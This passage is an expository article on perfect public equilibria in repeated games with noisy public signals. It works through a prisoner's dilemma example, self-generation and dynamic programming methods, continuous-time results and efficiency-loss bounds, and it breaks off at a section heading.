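# Perfect public equilibria in repeated games with imperfect public monitoring, and why they can be inefficient

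## Repeated games in which everyone sees the same noisy signal

A repeated game models a long-term relationship. A fixed group of players plays the same one-period game, called the stage game, over and over, and each player can make today's choice depend on what happened earlier. Economists use the model to study topics such as collusion among firms, informal insurance, dealings between companies and their suppliers, and trading on platforms like eBay (Wolitzky 2024, *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, MIT graduate lecture notes).

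In many repeated relationships, players cannot see one another's actions. A cartel member cannot see how many barrels a rival ships, but every member can see the market price, which falls both when someone overproduces and when demand is weak. Game theorists call such a shared, unreliable indicator a public signal. They usually study these games using perfect public equilibrium (PPE), in which each player's behaviour depends only on the history of public signals. These equilibria can sustain cooperation that would collapse in a single encounter, but some of the value of cooperation can still be lost, and in some games the loss persists however patient the players are.

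### The one-period game

The usual stage game for these questions is the prisoner's dilemma. Two partners simultaneously choose, without consulting each other, whether to cooperate (put in effort) or defect (shirk). The running example has the payoffs below, with player 1's payoff first. Wolitzky uses the same numbers, as does Karabegovic (2024) in *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring*.

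| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting gives a player exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever the partner does: 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other feasible outcome makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto efficient, because mutual cooperation would give both partners 2 instead of 0.

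### Repetition when actions are visible

Now let the partners play this game in every period, with no known last one. (If they knew which period was the last, both would defect in it, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in the period before, and so on back to the start.) Each player weighs next period's payoff by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, the payoff after that by δ², and so on. Patient players have δ near 1. To keep the total on the same scale as the table, game theorists multiply the discounted sum by 1 − δ:

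(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …)

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the payoffs in successive periods. A player who gets 2 in every period then has an average payoff of exactly 2. A player who gets 3 once and 0 ever after has 3(1 − δ), which at δ = 0.9 is only 0.3.

That comparison is enough to support cooperation if the partners can see each other's actions. Suppose both follow a grim trigger strategy, cooperating as long as everybody has cooperated and defecting forever after any defection. Conforming is worth 2 and defecting is worth 3(1 − δ), so nobody gains by defecting as long as δ is at least 1/3. The threat is credible because once both partners expect permanent defection, defecting is each one's best choice. The strategies are therefore subgame perfect, meaning that they form a Nash equilibrium from every point of the game onward, including points the players never reach if both conform.

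James Friedman proved the general version of this argument in the 1970s. Any payoffs that are better for everyone than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game are subgame perfect payoffs when players are patient enough. The folk theorem goes further and covers every feasible payoff that gives each player more than their guaranteed minimum, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that patient players can sustain all such payoffs in any two-player game. With three or more players, the result needs a mild condition on the set of feasible payoffs, which makes it possible to reward players for carrying out a punishment. In the running example the guaranteed minimum is 0, so patient partners could sustain 2 each. They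 could also sustain about 2.5 for one and 0.5 for the other by alternating between mutual cooperation and periods in which only the favoured partner defects.

Much of this depends on the players seeing each other's actions. Nobody defects in equilibrium, and everybody can see that, so the punishment is never carried out and no payoffs are lost. If somebody did defect, the others would also know whom to punish. They need to know this for the harsher punishments behind the folk theorem, in which the other players act together against one player. *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring* (Berwanger and Ramanujam, 2017) points out that such a threat works only if the deviator's identity becomes common knowledge among the others. Players can return to mutual defection without knowing who deviated, because it hurts everyone, including the victim.

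### From visible actions to a signal

In the running example, the partners do not see each other's effort. At the end of each period, both see the same signal, either good or bad, and the probability of each depends on how many of them defected.

| Number of players who defect | Probability of the bad signal | Probability of the good signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

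Players' own earnings give them no information beyond the public signal. Modellers treat the payoffs in the table as averages, so a cooperator does not see a payoff of −1 that would reveal the partner's defection. A player's earnings in a period depend only on that player's own action and the public signal, an assumption that Levin (2006) builds into the general model in *Repeated Games II*, lecture notes from Stanford. In the running example, a cooperator could receive 3 after a good signal and −7 after a bad one, and a defector 9 and −6. A cooperator then averages 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 7 = 2 with a cooperating partner and 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 7 = −1 with a defecting one, as the table requires.

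Game theorists classify repeated games by what each player observes. Under perfect monitoring, all players see all actions. Under public monitoring, they all see the same signal, as when firms choose their outputs in secret and then observe one market price. Under private monitoring, each player may see something different, as in Wolitzky's example of firms that set prices in secret and observe only their own sales. The running example has imperfect public monitoring, meaning that all players see the same signal but it does not reveal the actions with certainty.

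Whether players share a signal matters as much as how accurate it is. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the difficulty of private monitoring to the players' lack of common information. Xu (2025), in *ECON 6110, Microeconomic Theory III Section 9*, gives a two-period example. Two players play a prisoner's dilemma, then a game in which they want to match each other's choice, with one good and one bad way of matching. They would like to punish a defection by matching on the bad choice, but each gets a separate, slightly unreliable reading of the other's first move. A player who cooperated and then gets a bad reading reasons that the partner almost certainly got a good one and will make the good choice. The player therefore ignores the bad reading, the punishment never starts, and the two cannot support cooperation in the first period without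 randomising. A public signal removes this problem because each player knows that the other has seen it too.

### Public strategies and perfect public equilibrium

After several periods, a partner remembers the past signals, which form the public history, and their own past efforts, which the other has not seen. A public strategy depends only on the public history. A perfect public equilibrium is a profile of public strategies, one for each player, that forms a Nash equilibrium from every public history onward. The definition goes back to *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) and remains the usual choice in current theory, for instance in *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025).

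Subgame perfection, the usual requirement when actions are visible, "might have no bite" here, as Levin puts it. A subgame begins only when all players know exactly what has happened so far. Partners who cannot see each other's effort never reach such a point after the first period, so the only subgame is the whole game and every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect. Empty threats that subgame perfection would normally rule out could therefore survive.

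If player 2 uses a public strategy, player 1 gains nothing by conditioning on their private memory of their own past efforts. Player 2's future moves depend only on the signals, which both players have seen, and the stage-game payoffs do not depend on the past. Player 1 therefore faces the same future after any two histories with the same signals, even if player 1's efforts differed, and the same strategies are best after both. So player 1 has a best reply that is itself a public strategy, and checking a PPE requires looking for profitable deviations only among public strategies.

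A second benefit is that the game regains a repeating structure. After any sequence of signals, the players face the original game again, and their remaining plans form a PPE of it. Every PPE payoff can therefore be split into today's payoff and continuation payoffs, one for each signal, that are also PPE payoffs. The method of self-generation, which Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990) introduced in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, is based on this split.

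Private strategies, which also depend on a player's own past actions, can do better than public strategies only when players randomise. Wolitzky shows that for every sequential equilibrium without randomisation (roughly, an equilibrium in which each choice stays optimal given sensible beliefs about what the player has not seen), there is a PPE with the same outcomes. Mailath and Morris (2006) note in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring* that if every signal is possible after every combination of actions, as in the running example, every Nash equilibrium in public strategies is a PPE. They also found that many PPE in which one old signal can affect play forever stop being equilibria once each player reads the signal privately, even with very small discrepancies between the readings. Equilibria that depend only on the last few signals remain equilibria.

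A version of grim trigger based on signals illustrates the definition. Both partners cooperate until the first bad signal and defect forever after it. There are two kinds of public history to check. After a bad signal, each expects the other to defect in every period, so defecting is the best reply. Before any bad signal, let v be the average payoff from following the plan. Cooperating now yields 2(1 − δ) + 0.9δv, because with probability 0.9 the signal is good and the plan continues, and otherwise the future is worth 0. Defecting once yields 3(1 − δ) + 0.6δv. Cooperating is therefore a best reply if the immediate gain from defecting, 1 − δ, does not exceed the expected future loss, 0.3δv. Since v = 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 0.9δ), this condition reduces to δ ≥ 2/3, which is stricter than the δ ≥ 1/3 required when actions are visible.

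With noise, the partners are also punished even if neither ever shirks, because a bad signal still arrives in one period out of ten, on average, and then cooperation ends for good. As Xu observes, players in such an equilibrium predict one another's behavior correctly. Both know that the bad signal was an accident, but they carry out the punishment anyway, because ignoring bad signals would also let cheating go unpunished.

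### A signal that names no one

A public signal is anonymous if its probabilities depend only on how many players took each action, or on the total of their actions. The bad signal in the running example is anonymous because its probability depends only on how many players defected. Anonymous signals are common in applied models. *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) studies two partners whose venture succeeds with a probability equal to the sum of their efforts, up to a maximum of 1, so an hour less work by either partner lowers the chance of success by the same amount. A market price that depends on a cartel's total output is also anonymous.

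An anonymous signal can still be informative. A bad signal is four times as likely when one partner defects as when neither does (0.4 against 0.1, a likelihood ratio of 4), whichever partner defects. Suppose an arbitrator initially believes there is a 1 percent chance that player 1 alone shirked, a 1 percent chance that player 2 alone did, and a 98 percent chance that neither did. After a bad signal, the arbitrator should suspect both partners more, but equally, putting about 4 percent on each and 92 percent on bad luck. A partner who worked hard knows more than the arbitrator does but cannot prove it, because a shirker would also claim to have worked hard.

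If the partners knew that player 1 had shirked, player 1 could work alone for a while and player 2 could take it easy. The partnership would lose little, because player 1's loss would be player 2's gain. But a bad signal does not reveal who shirked. If player 1 always had to make a transfer to player 2 after a bad signal, player 2 would benefit from bad signals and have a new reason to cause them. If the transfer is worth x in average future payoff, player 2's gain from shirking rises from 1 − δ to 1 − δ + 0.3δx. Tossing a coin to decide who makes the transfer does not help either, because each partner is then as likely to receive it as to make it, and the expected penalty for shirking is zero. The remaining way to deter both partners is to make both worse off after a bad signal than after a good one, and this collective punishment falls on partners who did nothing wrong.

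With a separate signal about each partner, a bad signal about player 1 could shift future payoffs from player 1 to player 2 without tempting player 2 to shirk. For this reason, the central condition in the theorem of Fudenberg and colleagues requires patterns of play at which no deviation by one player changes the signal probabilities in the same way as a deviation by another. At mutual cooperation in the running example, the two possible defections change these probabilities identically.

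Economists have several kinds of evidence on how much value collective punishment destroys and when players can avoid that loss. Worked examples and models of particular industries give exact answers, but only for the payoffs, signals and strategies they assume. General theorems cover whole classes of games, though many hold only in the limit as players become perfectly patient, and they describe which payoffs are possible without predicting which ones people will reach. In laboratory experiments, researchers set the payoffs and the noise and can observe whether subjects punish after bad signals, though the stakes are small and the relationships short. Simulations replace the subjects with pricing algorithms, and their results depend on how the programmer built the algorithms. Records of real cartels cover firms with a great deal of money at stake, but they rarely include the probability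 of a bad signal when everyone behaves, which an economist would need to tell a costly accident from a justified punishment.

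## Computing the equilibrium payoffs by dynamic programming

Grim trigger is only one of many PPE in the running example. At δ = 0.9 it gives each partner 0.2/0.19, or about 1.05, whereas permanent cooperation would give 2. There are infinitely many other strategies, so testing them one at a time cannot show how much better the partners could do. Abreu and colleagues solved this problem by searching over payoffs instead of strategies. For a fixed discount factor, their method finds all the payoffs that PPE without randomised actions can give and shows how to build the strategies that produce them.

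### Today's payoff and a promise for each signal

Suppose a plan is to give player i an average payoff of vᵢ. The plan names the actions for today, written a, and a continuation payoff for each signal, wᵢ(good) and wᵢ(bad). Today counts for a share 1 − δ of the average and the future for a share δ, so the numbers must satisfy the value equation

vᵢ = (1 − δ) uᵢ(a) + δ [P(good | a) wᵢ(good) + P(bad | a) wᵢ(bad)].

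Players must also want to follow the plan. Let a′ be the same pair of actions except that player i has switched to something else. The incentive constraint is

vᵢ ≥ (1 − δ) uᵢ(a′) + δ [P(good | a′) wᵢ(good) + P(bad | a′) wᵢ(bad)],

and it must hold for each player and each possible switch.

Levin compares the promises w to the rewards an employer uses to motivate a worker. A court can enforce an employment contract, but each promise w must be a payoff that the players can reach by equilibrium play in the rest of the game.

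In the running example at δ = 0.9, a partner who defects from mutual cooperation gains 0.1 today and raises the probability of the bad signal by 0.3. The constraint is therefore 0.1 ≤ 0.9 × 0.3 × (w(good) − w(bad)), so each partner's continuation payoff must be at least 10/27, or about 0.37, lower after a bad signal than after a good one.

### Payoffs that support themselves

For any set W of payoff pairs, B(W) is the set of all payoff pairs that satisfy the value equation and the incentive constraints for some actions today and some promises from W. Abreu and colleagues call W self-generating if W lies inside B(W), meaning that promises from W can support every payoff in W. Their central result is that every payoff in a bounded self-generating set is a PPE payoff.

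In the running example, a set with only two members illustrates this. One member gives each partner 0 and the other gives each partner 5/3. We also assume that both partners see a public lottery, such as a coin toss, at the start of each period. This is called public randomisation, and it allows a promise to be a gamble between the two members.

To support a payoff of 0, both partners defect today and are promised 0 after either signal. The value equation holds because 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0. A partner who cooperated instead would get 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1.

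To support a payoff of 5/3, both partners cooperate today. After a good signal, the promised payoff is again 5/3. After a bad signal, they draw a lottery that starts permanent defection with probability 2/9 and otherwise lets them continue as after a good signal. The promised payoff after a bad signal is therefore 7/9 × 5/3, or about 1.296. The two conditions are then as follows.

- Value: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 1.667 + 0.1 × 1.296) = 0.2 + 1.467 = 1.667.
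- Payoff from defecting once: 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 1.667 + 0.4 × 1.296) = 0.3 + 1.367 = 1.667.

Defecting gives the same payoff as cooperating, so the incentive constraint holds with equality. If the lottery started permanent defection less often, it would not deter shirking. Starting it more often would still deter shirking but would lose more value to false alarms. Under grim trigger, the lottery always starts permanent defection, which is why the payoff is only 1.05. No symmetric PPE of this game gives each partner more than 5/3, since no milder penalty deters shirking.

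Some payoff sets are self-generating without a lottery. Levin works through a noisy prisoner's dilemma in which the players cooperate if the last signal was good and defect if it was bad. With the numbers of the running example, this plan is an equilibrium when δ is at least 10/11, or 0.909, so it just fails at 0.9. At δ = 0.95 it gives each partner 1.64 after a good signal and 1.45 after a bad one, and each payoff is generated using these two as continuation payoffs. The partners must also prefer to defect after a bad signal rather than cooperate to make a good one more likely. They do at δ = 0.95, because cooperating would lower today's payoff by 0.05 and raise future payoffs by only 0.036.

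### Why self-generation is enough

The proof builds the strategies directly, starting from a payoff v in a bounded self-generating set W. By definition, v comes with actions for the first period and a promise in W for each signal. The players take those actions and observe a signal. Since the promise attached to that signal is in W, it comes with its own actions and promises, which determine what the players do in the second period. Repeating this step assigns actions to every public history, which defines a public strategy for each player.

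The last step is to check that the players receive v and that nobody gains by deviating. After T periods, v equals the discounted payoffs so far plus δᵀ times the expected promise. Because W is bounded, the last term goes to zero as T grows, so the discounted payoffs sum to v. The incentive constraint rules out deviating once and then returning to the plan. A player who plans several deviations does at least as well by dropping the last one, then the one before it, and so on back to the first. Deviating forever does not help either, since payoffs after period T contribute at most a constant times δᵀ.

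The result would be false if W could be unbounded. Suppose the partners defect in every period, and let W be the set of all real numbers. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 today is supported by a promise of 11.1 tomorrow, which is supported by a promise of 12.3 the day after. Every step satisfies both conditions, but the promised payoffs never arrive and the partners get 0 forever.

The converse also holds, because every PPE payoff combines today's payoff with promised future payoffs that are also PPE payoffs. If E is the set of all PPE payoffs, then E = B(E). E is therefore self-generating, and it is the largest bounded self-generating set because it contains all the others.

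### Starting too large and shrinking

This fact leads to a procedure for finding E, which starts with the set W₀ of all feasible payoffs and applies B repeatedly. B(W₀) lies inside W₀ because averages of feasible payoffs are feasible. Any payoff that a set of promises supports is also supported by a larger set, so if one set contains another, B preserves the order. Each new set therefore lies inside the one before. The PPE payoffs never drop out, because E lies inside W₀, so E = B(E) lies inside B(W₀), and likewise at every later step.

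The limit of the sets is no larger than E. If a payoff v survives every step, then at each step some pair of actions and some promises support it. There are only finitely many pairs of actions, so one pair recurs infinitely often, and the promises that go with it have a limit point. The limiting promises belong to all of the sets and still satisfy the constraints, because these are weak inequalities. The surviving payoffs therefore form a bounded self-generating set, so they are all PPE payoffs.

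The running example shows the procedure at work if the partners always act alike. Levin points out that, with public randomisation, the payoffs of such equilibria form an interval, so only its two ends need computing. Start with the interval from 0 to 2. The bottom end stays at 0, which permanent defection supports. To reach the highest payoff, the partners cooperate today, promise the current top of the interval after a good signal, and promise 10/27 less after a bad one. Hence

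new top = 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (old top − 0.1 × 10/27) = 0.9 × old top + 1/6.

The top falls from 2 to 1.967, then to 1.937 and 1.910. Each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance to the limit, 5/3, and after 20 steps the top is 1.707. This is the highest payoff the partners could sustain if an outsider took over after 20 periods and gave them any feasible symmetric payoffs that the plan called for. The later the outsider takes over, the less this raises the payoff they can sustain.

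### Extreme promises, lotteries and patience

The lottery in the running example uses only the best and the worst symmetric payoffs. Abreu and colleagues showed that this pattern is general and called it the bang-bang property, after the control engineering term for a switch that is always fully on or fully off. An extreme point of a set is a point that is not an average of two other points in the set, such as the corner of a polygon. Under their assumptions, the players can support any equilibrium payoff with promises that are all extreme points of the equilibrium set. They also proved that, under further conditions, an efficient equilibrium must use extreme points after every history.

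The result assumes finitely many actions, no randomised actions, and that any signal possible after one combination of actions is possible after all others. It also requires a signal that varies continuously, such as a price, with no single value having positive probability. Suppose a plan promises a middling payoff whenever the price falls between 40 and 41. The players can divide this range into small intervals and promise the best payoff in some and the worst in the others. Because there are only finitely many actions, they can choose the intervals so that the expected promised payoff stays the same for each combination of actions. The price then serves as a lottery. A signal that is only good or bad can't be divided this way. The promise of 1.296 after a bad signal is not an extreme point, so the partners need an outside lottery to turn it into a gamble between 0 and 5/3.

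Without a lottery, the partners can vary the length of the punishment only in whole periods. At δ = 0.9, two periods of defection after each bad signal are too few to deter shirking. Three are enough, and each partner then gets 1.61, a little less than 5/3, because the punishment is slightly harsher than necessary.

Public randomisation also makes the equilibrium set convex, meaning that any average of two equilibrium payoffs is an equilibrium payoff too, since the players can let a lottery choose between the two equilibria. Abreu and colleagues used convexity to show that the equilibrium set can only grow as δ rises. Suppose promises w(y) support v at δ, and the players become more patient, with discount factor δ′. Replace each promise by a weighted average of v and w(y), with weight

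δ(1 − δ′) / (δ′(1 − δ))

on w(y) and the rest on v. Substituting the new promises into the value equation gives v again, and the two sides of the incentive constraint change in proportion. In the running example, grim trigger pays 5/3 at δ = 2/3, and there the constraint just holds. Moving to δ′ = 0.9 gives a weight of 2/9 on the old punishment, which is exactly the lottery above. More patient partners care more about the future, so a rarer punishment deters them equally well.

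The argument works only if the averages are in the set. In continuous time, where players act at every instant, Bernard and Frei (2016), in *The folk theorem with imperfect public information in continuous time*, proved that the set grows with patience when players have a public lottery, and noted that nobody knew whether it grows without one.

### Programs that carry out the iteration

A two-dimensional set of payoffs is much harder to track than an interval, because each application of B can produce a polygon with many more corners than the last. For games with visible actions and public randomisation, *Computing Supergame Equilibria* (Judd, Yeltekin and Conklin, 2003) avoids this problem by approximating the set. The method fixes a list of directions and computes how far the set extends in each one by linear programming (maximising a linear function under linear constraints). It first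 builds a convex outer set that contains all equilibrium payoffs, then a convex inner set that contains only equilibrium payoffs, and then strategies that support the inner set. The gap between the two sets bounds the error.

Karabegovic wrote a program for two players who see only a public signal and have a public lottery. It handles up to three actions per player and, efficiently, up to four signals. It starts from the feasible payoffs that give each player at least the guaranteed minimum and repeats these steps:

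1. Describe the current polygon by the straight lines that bound it.
2. For each pair of actions, add the incentive constraints, which are linear as well.
3. Compute all the payoffs that this pair of actions can give today with promises that satisfy the constraints.
4. Combine the results for all pairs of actions, include all averages of them, and list the corners of the new polygon.
5. Stop when the area changes by less than a chosen amount, 0.005 in the examples.

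The exact version was very slow because the number of corners grew, taking about 64 hours to reach the 17th step for a prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.9. Karabegovic then added a routine that drops corners that barely affect the shape, which cut the time to about 10 minutes. With this routine, the program met its stopping rule at the 44th step.

That prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the running example but much less informative signals. The bad signal has probability 1/3 if both cooperate and 1/2 if one defects, so a defection makes it only 1.5 times as likely, compared with 4 times in the running example. As a result, permanent defection is the only equilibrium in Karabegovic's game when δ is 0.8 or less, while the partners in the running example can cooperate from δ = 2/3 upward.

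Karabegovic also computed a duopoly in which each firm chooses one of three output levels. At δ = 0.9 the set converged at the 23rd step and covered nearly all feasible payoffs above the guaranteed minimum. Karabegovic attributes this to patience, but the signals matter too. Each of the four signals combines a good or bad reading for one firm with a good or bad reading for the other. A firm's reading is always good at the lowest output, always bad at the highest, and equally likely to be either at the middle one. A bad reading shows which firm caused it, unlike the single signal in the prisoner's dilemma. When δ was 0.5 or less, only the one-period equilibrium remained here too.

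The program stops after finitely many steps, so the exact version gives a set that contains all the PPE payoffs and possibly others. The remaining error can be much larger than the change in the last step. In the interval example, it is always nine times as large. The faster version adds an error in the other direction, because dropping corners from a convex polygon makes it smaller. Karabegovic acknowledges the loss of accuracy and leaves a method that approaches the set from inside for future work.

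### An equation for the boundary in continuous time

If players act continuously, the boundary of the payoff set can satisfy an equation that a computer can solve directly. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Actions in Continuous Time* (Sannikov, 2007) studies two players who watch a signal whose drift depends on their actions, with constant random noise added. A discount rate r replaces the discount factor, and patient players have r near 0.

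The players' continuation payoffs now form a point w = (w₁, w₂) that moves over time. If players get more today than their average payoff, they must get less later, so w drifts away from today's payoffs g(a) at rate r(w − g(a)). Player i's continuation payoff also changes when the signal is better or worse than expected, in proportion to a sensitivity βᵢ. These sensitivities provide the incentives, so each player's action must maximise today's payoff plus βᵢ times the action's effect on the signal's drift.

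When the pair of continuation payoffs is on the boundary of the equilibrium set, noise in the public signal must move it along the boundary, because any random movement across the boundary would sooner or later carry the pair outside the set, to payoffs that no equilibrium supports. Where the boundary slopes downward, moving along it raises one player's future payoff and lowers the other's, so these transfers provide incentives without destroying value.

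Random movement along the tangent to a curve still drifts off the curve, just as someone who walks straight ahead from a point on a circle ends up outside it. The drift outward equals r²κ‖β‖²/2, where κ is the curvature of the boundary and ‖β‖ the length of the pair (β₁, β₂). The point stays on the boundary if the bookkeeping drift pulls it inward at the same speed. Setting the two equal, and choosing the actions and sensitivities that allow the greatest curvature, gives

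κ(w) = max 2 N · (g(a) − w) / (r‖β‖²),

where N is the outward direction at right angles to the boundary. The maximum covers all pairs of actions for which sensitivities along the boundary provide incentives. Sannikov solved the equation numerically for a partnership and a duopoly and published the programs. The solution also yields the strategies, since the position of the point on the boundary determines what both players do next. Hashimoto (2010), in *Corrigendum to "Games With Imperfectly Observable Actions in Continuous Time"*, found an error in the proof of one of the lemmas behind the main theorem and repaired it with a harmless extra assumption.

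The single equation works only for two players, because the boundary has N − 1 curvatures at each point when there are N players. *A new characterization of perfect public equilibrium payoffs in repeated games* (Staudigl, 2015) replaces it with a partial differential equation that handles any number of players and reduces to Sannikov's condition when there are two.

Sannikov also assumed that the signal can distinguish one player's deviations from the other's. Bernard (2023), in *Continuous-Time Games with Imperfect and Abrupt Information*, dropped this assumption and added sudden events, such as scandals that hit a firm's sales. When such an event occurs, continuation payoffs can jump to any point in the equilibrium set, so the boundary at one point depends on the shape of the whole set. Bernard handles this by iteration, as Abreu and colleagues did. Each round solves an explicit differential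 equation for a new boundary, allowing jumps to any point in the previous round's set. The resulting sets converge to the set of PPE payoffs.

Bernard's main example is a partnership in which each partner gets 2 if both work and 0 if neither does. If only one works, that partner gets −1 and the other gets 4. The partners see a stream of revenue and occasional demand shocks, which arrive 17 times as often when one partner shirks as when both work. A number γ between 0 and 1 measures how much of the information comes through the shocks. At r = 5, both partners will work if each loses at least 5/(8γ) in continuation payoff at every shock. The best symmetric payoff is then 1.875. It falls short of 2 by 0.125, the average loss from punishing shocks that occur although both are working. If γ is below 1/3, the required loss is larger than the most a partner can lose, and they cannot sustain joint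 effort.

The bang-bang property fails here, as it does with two signals and no lottery. When γ is above 1/3, the best equilibrium requires a punishment payoff in the interior of the payoff set. A permanent return to shirking would also deter the partners from deviating, but it would destroy so much value that the equilibrium payoff would fall below 1.875. The property can also fail with a purely continuous signal that cannot distinguish the two players' deviations, which surprised Bernard.

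### What the players must know about the discount factor

For given stage-game payoffs, signal probabilities and discount factor, the method determines exactly which payoffs a PPE can give. It can settle questions that examples leave open, because if a payoff lies outside one of the shrinking sets, no PPE gives it. But at δ = 0.9, partners in the running example can each get any amount from 0 to 5/3, and the method gives no reason to expect one of these payoffs over another.

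The strategies also depend on the exact value of δ, which players are unlikely to know, since they may be unsure how long their relationship will last or what future interest rates will be. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines which equilibria survive when the same strategies must be optimal for every discount factor above some threshold. The concept is named after David Blackwell, who used this criterion for single-person decision problems in 1962.

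Mixed play, in which players randomise over their actions, can raise payoffs when the signal is weak. Cavounidis and colleagues use the payoffs of the running example with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for the bad signal when none, one or both partners defect. A second defection therefore raises the chance of a bad signal much more than the first does. If each partner defects about 5 percent of the time, the other's defections become easier to detect, and the best symmetric payoff for very patient partners rises from 1 to about 1.04.

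Requiring optimality at all high discount factors rules out this kind of play. Players who randomise must be indifferent between the actions they might take. The difference between two actions' expected payoffs is a sum of terms in 1, δ, δ² and so on, one for each period. If the sum is zero for a whole range of discount factors, every term must be zero, so the two actions must give the same expected payoff in every period. But the actions lead to different signal probabilities, and later play must depend on the signals to give anyone an incentive to forgo a short-term gain. For almost all payoffs and signal probabilities, at least one term is therefore nonzero. Cavounidis and colleagues conclude that, without a public lottery, a PPE of this kind must prescribe either pure actions or a Nash equilibrium of the stage game after every public history. If the players have a lottery and a separate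 signal about each of them, some other mixed actions can survive.

The method of Abreu and colleagues does not directly find such equilibria, because the operator B changes with δ. In the running example, switching to permanent defection with probability 2/9 after each bad signal deters shirking at every discount factor from 0.9 upward, so the partners need not know δ exactly. But this plan is worth 1.67 to each partner at δ = 0.9 and only 0.63 at δ = 0.99, because permanent defection begins after 45 periods on average and more patient partners give more weight to the periods that follow.

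Cavounidis and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a second lottery that decides when the players discard the history and restart the game. Past signals matter less when the game may restart, so patient players who expect restarts have the same incentives as less patient players who do not. If the partners restart with probability 1/11 each period, even in the middle of a punishment, the plan is an equilibrium at every δ from 0.99 upward, and at δ = 0.99 it is again worth 5/3 to each partner.

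## Worked examples in which a shared bad signal costs efficiency

The best plans so far give the partners in the running example 5/3 each, a total of 10/3 against 4 under permanent cooperation. All of these plans treat the partners alike and use only pure actions. No PPE of this game gives them a higher total at any discount factor below 1, even if they take different roles or randomise.

### Why the total cannot exceed 10/3

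The proof follows the method of Radner and colleagues. Fix δ and let V be the highest total payoff in any PPE. Take an equilibrium that gives V, and suppose that both partners cooperate in the opening period. Each would gain 1 − δ by defecting and would raise the probability of the bad signal by 0.3. To deter this, each partner's continuation payoff must be at least (1 − δ)/(0.3δ) lower after a bad signal than after a good one. The partners have only one signal, so both reductions follow the same event. If W(good) and W(bad) are their total continuation payoffs, then

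W(bad) ≤ W(good) − 2(1 − δ)/(0.3δ).

Bad signals arrive with probability 0.1 even when nobody defects, so on average the partners bear a tenth of this reduction:

V = 4(1 − δ) + δ[0.9 W(good) + 0.1 W(bad)] ≤ (4 − 2/3)(1 − δ) + δW(good).

W(good) is the total payoff of a PPE, so it cannot exceed V. Replacing W(good) with V gives V ≤ (10/3)(1 − δ) + δV, and therefore V ≤ 10/3.

If only one partner cooperates in the opening period, their payoffs in that period total 3 − 1 = 2. The continuation payoffs again cannot exceed V in total, so V ≤ 2(1 − δ) + δV, and therefore V ≤ 2. If both defect, the same step gives V ≤ 0. The limit of 10/3 therefore holds whatever the partners do first. Because the proof bounds only the sum of their payoffs, it also covers equilibria that favour one partner. The self-generating pair of 0 and 5/3 reaches the limit.

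### What a false alarm costs

The same steps work for any signal that is either good or bad. Let g be a player's one-period gain from defecting, p₀ the probability of the bad signal when nobody defects, and p₁ its probability after one defection. Deterring the player requires a fall in continuation payoff of (1 − δ)g/(δ(p₁ − p₀)) after a bad signal. This happens with probability p₀ in every period, so it costs the player, per period of cooperation,

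g × p₀/(p₁ − p₀) = g/(ℓ − 1),

where ℓ = p₁/p₀ is the likelihood ratio. In the running example, g is 1 and ℓ is 4, so each partner loses 1/3 and keeps 5/3. In Karabegovic's prisoner's dilemma, where ℓ is only 1.5, the loss is 2 per partner, which is all that mutual cooperation is worth, so partners who always act alike and do not randomise get nothing from repetition, however patient they are.

The discount factor does not appear in the formula because patience has two effects that cancel. A more patient partner is deterred by a smaller fall in average future payoff, 0.034 at δ = 0.99 compared with 0.37 at δ = 0.9, but also gives future payoffs more weight. Defecting gains 1 unit of today's payoff and raises the chance of punishment by 0.3, so the punishment must take away 1/0.3, or 3.33, of those units at any δ. False alarms occur in one period in ten on average, so the expected loss is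 a third of a unit per period.

Kobayashi, Ohta and Sekiguchi (2008), in *Optimal Sharing Rules in Repeated Partnerships*, derived the formula for partners who differ in ability and in the cost of effort, extending one that Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce had published in 1991 for symmetric equilibria. In their model a success brings in an income X, and the partners agree in advance how to divide it. One might hope that a clever division would remove the loss. It cannot, because raising one partner's share strengthens that partner's incentive and weakens the other's. The total loss turns out to be

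probability of failure × (s₁ + s₂ − X),

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares that would make each partner work in a single period without any threat.

In one numerical example, a partnership has an income of 4 and a 91 percent chance of success when both partners work. Partner 1 has an effort cost of 1 and would need a share of 2.5, while partner 2 has a cost of 1.41 and would need 2.82. These shares exceed the income by 1.32. Multiplying this excess by the 9 percent chance of failure gives a loss of 0.12, which reduces the partners' total payoff from 1.23 to 1.11. This is still more than the 0.64 they could get in a single period, when at most one of them would work.

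The division of income does affect how patient the partners must be. In this example the best division gives 1.81 to partner 1 and 2.19 to partner 2, and it sustains the total of 1.11 whenever δ is at least 0.552. Kobayashi and colleagues also let the partners agree on shares that vary with past outcomes, but this did not change the maximum total. If the partners can commit to throwing away all income during a punishment, the threat becomes harsher and the required δ falls to 0.543, but patient partners still get no more than 1.11.

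### Randomising does not help here

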